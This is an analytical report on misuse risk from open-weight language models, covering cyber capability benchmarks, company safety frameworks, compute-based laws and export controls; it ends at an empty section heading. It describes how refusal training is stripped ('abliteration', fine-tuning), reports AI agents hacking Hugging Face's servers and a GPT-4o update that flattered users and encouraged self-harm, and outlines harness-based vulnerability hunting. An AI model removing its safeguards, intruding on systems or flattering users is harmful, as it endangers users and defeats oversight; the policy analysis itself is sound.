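# Capability thresholds and the misuse risk of releasing open-weight language models

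## Open weights, misuse and the tests that measure capability

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on text and then writes text, including computer code, in response to a user's input. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, and the result is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models this way, and OpenAI has also done so.

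Releasing a model's weights creates a risk of misuse, because a model that helps one person repair software can help another break into it. Developers and governments have tried to define how capable a model must be before its release adds serious risk. They use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards, delays the release or prevents it. The abilities of concern include autonomous vulnerability discovery, in which a model finds flaws in software with little human help, and assistance with biological weapons.

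"Risk" can mean absolute risk, the harm a model could enable regardless of what else is available, or marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already enable. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define marginal risk similarly in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can have high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one has already been widely downloaded. Marginal risk bears more directly on a single release decision, but it needs a baseline, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Marginal risk can also mislead over time, because small increases in capability across a series of releases can add up to a large change.

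### What a release gives away, and what it offers

A model can be open-weight without being open-source. Bengio and colleagues use "open-source" for models whose developers also publish essential components such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which components are essential. The weights are enough for misuse, since someone who has them can run the model and train it further without the original data.

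Zhang orders forms of access from systems a company keeps for itself, through hosted services and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. The important dividing line is whether the weights can be downloaded. If they can't, the developer can still update its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down.

Much of the protection on a closed model comes from the software and staff around it. Classifiers read prompts and answers and block those that look harmful. Monitoring picks up patterns of misuse, and the developer can check who its customers are and ban accounts. A developer can publish its classifiers with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off. Monitoring and bans do not carry over to open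 weights, because requests no longer pass through anything the developer controls.

The safeguards that remain once a model's weights are released are those trained into it, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers such training often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One family of methods for reversing it is called "abliteration". A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That count shows how common the practice is, but it doesn't measure how capable the altered models are or show what people do with them. Casper and colleagues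 argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant designs can at best make removing them laborious.

Users also get closed models to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and researchers have stripped safeguards through the paid fine-tuning services that some developers run. But a developer who learns of the problem can respond. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which cannot be rolled back this way. A hosting site can make a model harder to get by removing it, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

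If a developer underestimates a closed model's capabilities, the mistake lasts only until someone notices it, but releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, so the mistake is permanent. Its effects also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern. Researchers also have trouble tracking where a published model goes and what its many modified versions do, so a lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

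Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. AISI observes that a company building on an open-weight model has a base that the provider cannot alter or withdraw. The company can also adapt the model to its own work, pay only for computing, and host it privately so that no data go back to the developer. Researchers get access that an interface does not provide. DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also lists wider red teaming (deliberate attempts by outsiders to find a model's faults) and less market concentration as benefits.

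Defence is the most contested benefit of open weights. CBS News reports that when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights and arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

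Zhang doubts that broad access favours defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must cover them all, and AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully inside the systems that attackers most want to reach. The Hugging Face case supports the companies' narrower point that refusals can hamper legitimate security work. It does not settle whether such defenders need public weights or only vetted access to a model that will not refuse their requests.

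### The model and whatever a user adds to it

A set of weights does nothing on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with the other components that make it usable. The developer assembles most of that system for a closed product, but the user does so after the weights are released. A developer that tests only the bare model in a chat window therefore learns little about what it is about to publish.

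A user can add four main things to a model: a harness, further training, context and computing power. A harness (also called a scaffold) is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. With one, the model can read a program's source code, try something, look at the result and try again. Further training can remove refusals or raise the model's skill at a particular job. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens (word fragments), that the model can take into account at once, and a user can fill it with source code or reference material. A user who can pay for more computing power can raise the token budget, which is the total number of tokens the model may read and write over a whole task, or run the same task many times.

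Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, can conflict with keeping results comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens a task and a simple scaffold so that results stay comparable over the years, and that this artificially lowers success rates. The institute also made no special effort to optimise open models when it compared them with closed ones, so the comparison probably understates the open models a little. Such tests may rank models correctly even though they underestimate absolute capability, but a threshold depends on the absolute level. A released model's weights also stay the same while harnesses improve and computing gets cheaper, so a score from the month of release is closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than to an upper bound.

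Attackers differ in what they can add to a model. Zhang proposes that developers state before testing which attacker they have in mind, and describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A test run with professional hacking tools and a budget of many millions of tokens represents a different attacker than a few questions typed by a novice. Unless developers specify the attacker, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or the assumption of a weak attacker. Zhang also reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, warned the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This warning applies especially to open weights, because a clean result would have to cover every modification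 that anyone makes later.

### Four tasks that go by the name of hacking

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Finding one in a real program means searching a lot of code. The median project in the benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines.

Someone who finds a suspected flaw must still prove that it has an effect by producing a proof of concept, an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. It also cites a median of 324 days for automated tools to expose vulnerabilities in the open-source projects that Google tests continuously. Reports without a proof of concept may be false alarms, and maintainers who get many of them can lose a lot of time.

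An exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability, takes more than a crash. The attacker has to turn the crash into controlled reading and writing of memory, get past the defences that modern software uses to confine the damage from memory errors, and finally make the machine run code of the attacker's choosing. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, criticise earlier tests for counting a crash as success, because this hides the difficult steps. *ExploitGym* (2026) also treats exploitation as a separate capability, which defenders can use to check whether their protections work.

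The next task is attacking an organisation, in which the intruder surveys the network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and continues a long plan when parts of it fail. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* separates narrow technical skills, which have a defined goal and a clear test of success, from broad agentic tasks, which are open-ended. The first three tasks here are mostly narrow, while a network attack draws heavily on broad skills, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

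Attackers can also do harm without finding a zero-day vulnerability, which is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker publishes a fix, attackers routinely work backwards from it to find the flaw and reach machines whose owners have not yet installed the update. The time between when a fix is published and when users install it is called the patch gap. A model that never finds a new flaw could still do harm within that gap if it quickly turns published fixes into exploits. A threshold based only on finding zero-days would miss this risk.

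### The tests

Capture-the-flag challenges are the oldest test format in common use. The solver must break into a small system with a deliberate weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Grading is easy because the answer either contains the flag or does not. Wang and colleagues object that the puzzles' idealised setting often leaves out the complications of real software. The solver also knows that there is a weakness to find.

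AISI's narrow tasks are also self-contained and cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and attacks on websites and cryptography. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses 70 of the suite's 96 tasks, in four levels of difficulty: 18 for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in security, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

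AISI has also estimated or measured how long each task in the suite takes a human, so that it can express a model's ability as the length of task the model completes with a given reliability. Experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. The suite is therefore weakest for long tasks, the range where a threshold for dangerous capability would probably fall.

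CyberGym tests models on real software flaws instead of puzzles. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects from the records of OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that tests such projects with random inputs. In the main task, the model receives the source code from before the repair and a description that includes the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. It must then write an input that triggers the flaw. An input passes the automatic scoring if it sets off a memory-error detector in the old version of the program but not in the repaired version.

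A good result on the main task thus means that a model can confirm a flaw described to it. Level 0 tests open-ended discovery by giving the model the code without a description. Level 3, the most generous setting, adds the crash location and the repair to the code and description, which imitates the patch gap. Interpreting a CyberGym score therefore requires knowing the level. The collection consists of memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by citing industry reports in which such errors make up more than 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities, but it leaves out flaws that produce no memory error, such as a mistake in the logic of a login page. The successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, has 920 instances in which the model must find the flaw, trigger it and write the repair.

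ExploitBench starts roughly where the main CyberGym task ends. Lee and Brumley built the test from 41 V8 flaws reported in 2024 or later. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser. It runs on billions of devices, and its makers have hardened it heavily against attack. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the published fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of a round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

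A model's score depends on the stages it reaches. The 16 achievements are grouped into five tiers, which run from executing the faulty code, through triggering the flaw and gaining limited control of memory inside V8's protective sandbox, to controlling memory outside it and finally executing the attacker's own code. Automatic checks with freshly randomised values verify each step, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or memorising an address. Lee and Brumley test a model on each flaw three times and credit every stage reached in any run, which measures the limits of its ability better than its reliability.

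ExploitBench also separates the effect of the model from that of its harness. Every model runs under one uniform program, then again with prompts that nudge it when it stalls or stops early. For one model, Lee and Brumley also tried the vendor's own command-line tool. *ExploitGym* is broader, with 898 instances, including 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, but it records a single outcome for each, while ExploitBench records how far up the ladder the model got. A model that regularly gets within a step of full control can therefore place high on the ladder, but it would score nothing on a test that counts only the last step.

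Evaluators usually test the network attack on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts an attack of many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a corporate network of 4 subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The aim is to extract data from a protected internal database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones towards it. The model has standard penetration-testing software and can use up to 100 million tokens, forty times what AISI allows for a narrow task.

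The range is easier than a real target, as its makers openly state. The model starts with access to the network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists other differences: there are no active defenders or defensive tools, noisy actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty, and the designers built in a path to the goal. Completing the range shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it access.

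Failures are harder to interpret because the usual measure is the average number of steps completed. When a model stops at some step, AISI cannot tell from the count whether it lacked the technical skill for that step or lost track of a long task. The difference matters for open weights because a better harness might fix the second problem but would help much less with the first.

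## Written thresholds in company frameworks and law

AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use and published them in voluntary safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed its thresholds and can rewrite them. Laws mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than capability but a poorer guide to danger.

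### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far below it. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

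| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". | The model gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. |
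| Critical | A "tool-augmented model" finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, with no human intervening. Alternatively, a model plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the gravest US category. Alternatively, someone can connect it to equipment and it completes the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat unaided. |

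None of these definitions contains a number. OpenAI does not specify how hardened a "reasonably hardened" target is, or how many systems count as "many". It decides in advance which scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a level, but those scores don't settle whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's top management. Two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model is High.

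The cyber wording for High requires discovery and exploitation together. A model that finds serious flaws but can't exploit them would not qualify by that route, even though a skilled attacker could write the exploits. The phrase "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" is broad enough to cover the patch gap, in which the maker has fixed a flaw but many users haven't installed the fix. The exploit part of the Critical definition counts only zero-days.

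Two of the Critical definitions assume that the model has tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains the company's first use of the Critical level in similar terms, saying that "with the right tools and access" the model Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems. The High definition for cyber doesn't mention tools, but a model can't automate an attack without software that runs its commands. Under OpenAI's testing rules, testers are to use the best available software of this kind (scaffolds), the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. Someone who judges a model by its answers in a chat window is therefore not following the framework.

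The definitions date from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyber and announced that the company needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, still citing the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The 2025 text was clear enough for OpenAI to apply, but it set no standard of safeguards for a Critical model and only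 required the company to halt further development until it had specified one.

In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It sorts cyber and biological capabilities into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definitions almost unchanged, and Tier 2 closely follows the High definitions, except that in cyber it refers to the help a model gives "small organizations". OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in its announcement, but the newer document defines the harm to prevent far more broadly, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The two documents thus attach nearly the same descriptions of ability to very different amounts of harm. OpenAI seems not to have derived the descriptions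 from an estimate of how much damage a model at each level would do.

### What company frameworks imply for open release

OpenAI's framework does not outright ban publishing the weights of a High model. It treats releasing weights as a change in deployment that can call for a new assessment, and the company must then show that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework lists three kinds of argument that safeguards work against malicious users: the model robustly refuses, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. The last two fail once anyone can download the model. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any safeguard, which would greatly weaken the first.

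A High rating also requires security controls, including for the weights. Protecting weights from theft serves little purpose if they are then published, so a High rating nearly rules out open release in practice, although OpenAI does not say so. The company released gpt-oss-120b after judging it to be below High, so the exact position of the threshold mattered a great deal.

Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, revised its framework in April 2026 and described the new version as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas (cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control) and works back to threat scenarios that could produce them. A model's risk level depends on how much it would help someone carry out such a scenario.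 The first version, from February 2025, named outcomes such as the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network protected to the best current standard, and the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

Meta's most important change was to the test that links a model to an outcome. Its 2025 framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, while the 2026 version asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. The old test considered only marginal risk and was very hard to meet, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another available model also enables. Under the new test, a model can cross the threshold even when similar models exist.

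Meta plans for five kinds of deployment: open release, closed release and three more limited forms. It promises a report for every open or closed release of a frontier model, and an updated report when a model moves from closed to open. It tests models before adding safety measures, using the scaffolding and tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". Meta controls what is available in a product, but the phrase has no natural limit for an open release, because any user can build better scaffolding the following month. Meta treats new tools or scaffolding that materially raise dangerous capabilities as a reason for a new report only if it releases them itself.

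Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps those of its main Gemini models closed. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April, is built around Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities needed. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The level for biological and other weapons of mass destruction required similar help for actors with low to medium resources. These definitions are partly marginal because they refer to additional harm, but they are looser than OpenAI's because they name no target, tool or degree of autonomy.

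Google DeepMind (2025) has since updated its announcement of that version to explain that version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary on the revision, each critical level comes with recommended security and other mitigations. As with OpenAI, a recommendation to protect a model's weights from theft is hard to reconcile with publishing them.

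No Chinese company is among the twelve in METR's comparison, although Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which releases open-weight models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. Moonshot AI came close to stating a threshold for its own releases when it announced the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Indian Express quotes the company's aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

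Moonshot's sentence doesn't say whether the frontier includes closed models. If it does, the company could publish a model far more capable than any other open model and still keep its promise. The promise is much stricter if the frontier consists only of open models. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its new model's training and reported that this lowered the model's score on an internal test, but nobody has independently verified this. The new model still outperformed its predecessor.

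### Absolute risk, marginal risk and lag

An absolute threshold depends only on what the model can do. Under OpenAI's Critical level, for example, a model that can break into hardened systems without help is Critical even if other models can do the same. Such a rule is stable, and a developer can apply it without knowing what its competitors will release. Its weakness is that once a comparable model is public, blocking another deprives researchers and companies of a useful model, while attackers use the one they already have.

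A marginal threshold depends on how much risk a release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a misuse risk should name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and show evidence of the risk that open models add. The analysis should also cover how easily defenders can respond, and state its assumptions. They reviewed research on dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

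That finding rests on evidence from early 2024, and today's models are far more capable. The argument for the method holds up better. Attackers had tools for finding software flaws long before language models, and a novice could read about pathogens in a library. A test that shows only that a model can answer a dangerous question would also count search engines as dangerous, because it doesn't measure how much the model adds to what people could already do.

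A rule that limits how far a new model may exceed the best open-weight model does not cap overall capability, because each release can raise the baseline. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hypothetical test scored from 0 to 100, and developers may publish any model that beats the current best open one by no more than 5 points. Five successive releases scoring 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70 would all comply, but together they would raise the best open score by 20 points. If models begin to write reliable exploits at a score of 65, the fourth release crosses that point, even though its developer can truthfully report that it added only 4 points to what was already available.

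The developers in this example could be different companies in different countries, so the total rise could happen without any of them intending it. A tighter limit would not solve the problem. A limit of 2 points would only spread the same rise over ten releases, and a test with a measurement error of 2 or 3 points is too imprecise to enforce that limit.

A rule with a fixed baseline, which counted every gain from the original 50 and allowed 10 points in total, would stop the third model, at 62. OpenAI's High level for biology already has a fixed baseline, because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021 rather than with last month's releases. A novice in 2026 may have access to several capable open-weight models, but none of them raises the baseline, so although the definition looks marginal, over time it works almost like an absolute one.

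However, fixing the baseline brings back the weakness of absolute rules. If a developer that ignores the rule publishes a model at 70, stopping another developer from publishing one at 62 protects nobody. For this case, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also make the change public and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

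Fortune (2025) interpreted the revised framework to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is a fair reading of where the clause could lead, although the clause lowers the safeguards rather than removing them. The final condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is easy to meet when the rival's model is open-weight, because users can strip out that model's safeguards and almost any protection would be stronger. A single careless release could therefore loosen the rules for every developer with a similar clause. Developers would have to reason well about overall risk to avoid this.

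The remaining approach is to keep open-weight models a certain time or distance behind closed ones. Moonshot's aim amounts to this if its "absolute frontier" includes closed models. The lag can help defenders, who can use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before the same ability becomes freely available. This approach is also easy to explain, and anyone can check release dates.

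A lag rule does not limit how capable the models that developers eventually publish can be. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on the invented test and open models must stay six months behind. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, open models will also be gaining 4 points a month six months later, without anyone breaking the rule. The delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it, and patches don't protect users who don't install them. Treating a closed model as the baseline for misuse is also a problem, because its developer can monitor and ban users. An open-weight model with the same score gives attackers access without these controls.

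A developer can combine these approaches, using an absolute level to identify models that need scrutiny and a marginal comparison to judge whether withholding a model would still prevent harm. The example above suggests that the comparison needs a fixed date and a limit on the total rise. None of the company frameworks described here sets such a limit for open releases across the industry, and a single company would struggle to enforce one.

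### Laws based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold on training compute, which a developer knows before anyone tests the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

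The Act exempts developers of open-source models from supplying certain technical documentation, provided that the licence lets people use, modify and share the model and that the weights are public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk lose this exemption. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models adequately. The Act does not prohibit publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

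Other governments have chosen a threshold ten times higher. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the figure of 10²⁶ operations from a 2023 executive order by President Biden to a California law and to China's draft export rules. The difference matters for open weights. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2×10²⁵ operations. That is twice the European threshold, so these models would be presumed risky under the EU's rules, but it is only a fifth of the compute threshold in the California law and China's draft rules.

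Training compute is a rough guide to a model's ability, and an increasingly poor one for this purpose. Many large models activate only a small part of their network for each task, and ChinaTalk points out that counting training operations makes such models look weaker than they are. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of its skill with less compute. Nor does training compute account for what a user later adds with a better harness. The measure is still attractive because regulators can apply it to every developer without first agreeing on how to test for hacking ability.

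In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Department of Commerce, supported using marginal risk to assess open-weight models in a report ordered by President Biden. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on publishing weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risks, compare it with agreed indicators and remain able to act. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the development of open-weight models.

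### Export controls before and after publication

Export law has been the more active field since then. In January 2025 the US government placed export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. It rescinded the rule that May. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for all customers worldwide. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the licence requirement to the models' hacking capabilities and reports that the government had removed the controls by early July.

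The episode shows how much control a government can have over access to a closed model. A letter to one company ended access everywhere, and a later decision restored it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter could at most have stopped the next release.

FDD also describes a debate in Beijing about how to balance the government's policy of spreading open models against the dangers of more capable ones. As a result, two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and 23 of the 40 are in AI. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, and would restrict the export of AI-assisted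 tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Exporters of restricted items need a licence.

This is the only legal measure here that names vulnerability discovery. It describes a type of tool and sets no score or level of ability, so its reach will depend largely on how officials treat a general-purpose model that does the same work. A coding model that becomes a vulnerability-discovery tool when a user adds a harness is harder to classify than a scanner sold to security firms, which plainly qualifies.

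Large models have their own entry in the draft. ChinaTalk reports that an exporter would need a licence for the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model exceeds any one of three lines:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another name for weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations, which may concern overall performance but also usage, safety or training efficiency.

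The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as applying only to models trained on "important data" that also pass the size or ranking line. On ChinaTalk's reading, the parameter line has the most immediate effect. No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but four have at least 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers choose the number of parameters, so they could design models to stay just below the line. The ranking line is a relative threshold, like a marginal rule, but it works differently because a model could escape control without becoming less capable if others improved and pushed it out of the top ten.

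The draft would not do much to stop open releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic publication. Open-source development would receive automatic licences, so companies could go ahead with exports once they had registered them. The spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure and acquisition by non-state actors as reasons for the controls, but open release is the easiest way for such actors to obtain a model. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The temporary registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing, so the government may learn of some releases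 beforehand.

According to the National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026), the additions to the list were still a draft in late October, open for comment until 15 November, but the duty to register exports in all 40 fields had applied since 16 October.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint is before publication, while one company holds the only copies of the weights. After publication, copies are on computers in many countries, and there is no exporter left for a licence rule to regulate. Export controls can still apply to some hosted services. The Straits Times reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export under the Chinese draft.

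Access to hardware can also still be restricted, at least for the largest models. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds, so running it requires owning or renting a server with many chips. Controls on chips and checks on cloud customers could make that harder for some attackers. They would hardly affect a state with its own data centres, and they wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on computers they already own.

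## Experiments that change the tools around the model

Several of the thresholds above depend on what a model can do with tools. Researchers can estimate how much tools matter by keeping the model the same and changing the harness, meaning the tools around it. In the experiment with the largest gain so far, better tools raised one model's successes from 3 of 40 simulated networks to 37. Other studies found small gains or none, and some small open-weight models could not use a good harness at all.

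### How a harness finds flaws

A language model on its own can read code in its prompt and say that a line looks dangerous, but it can't run the program to check. A harness carries out commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a program, and adds the results to the text the model reads next.

Suppose a program reads image files that include captions. The model reads the code and notices that the program sets aside space for 100 characters, with no obvious check on the caption's length. It writes a test file with a longer caption, and the harness runs the program on that file. If the program rejects the file, there must be a check somewhere else in the code, which the model can find and read. If the program crashes, the model's guess was probably right.

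A harness also has to manage the model's context window, because the output of every command takes up room in it. One solution is to divide the work among several copies of the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes an auditing system that began as about 450 lines of instructions. Three copies first work out how the program is built, then others each look for one class of attack, and a final group tries to disprove what they report. Cloudflare advises builders to make such a system work with any model. This is sensible advice for defenders, but the same design would let an attacker switch to a better open-weight model on the day of its release.

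Some tools require the user to respond to their output as they run. A debugger, for example, lets a person pause a program, inspect its memory, and decide what to look at next. EnIGMA, a hacking agent that academic researchers published in 2024, was an early attempt to give models such interactive tools for capture-the-flag challenges.

The most valuable part of the loop is an automatic check on whether the model is right. A crash that recurs whenever the program receives the same input is much stronger evidence of a bug than a written report. With such a check, a user can let the model make thousands of attempts and look only at the ones that worked, so even a model that is usually wrong can be useful.

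A model's review of its own findings is a weaker check. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and harness search the same code and then review their own findings. The models rejected 1,232 reports, but later review judged 680 of them correct. Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings the models had kept, but after duplicates were removed, the models had discarded 455 valid findings and kept 3,979.

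Automatic checks can also go wrong. In *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw that crashed a program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once threw away valid proofs of the flaw. They also tested two AI repair tools on a set of known flaws. On manual review, 38 per cent of one tool's patches and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong, although all of them had passed the automatic tests. Models are likely to make faster progress on memory errors, where a crash gives clear feedback, than on mistakes in a program's logic, which often cause no crash.

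### The same model with better tools

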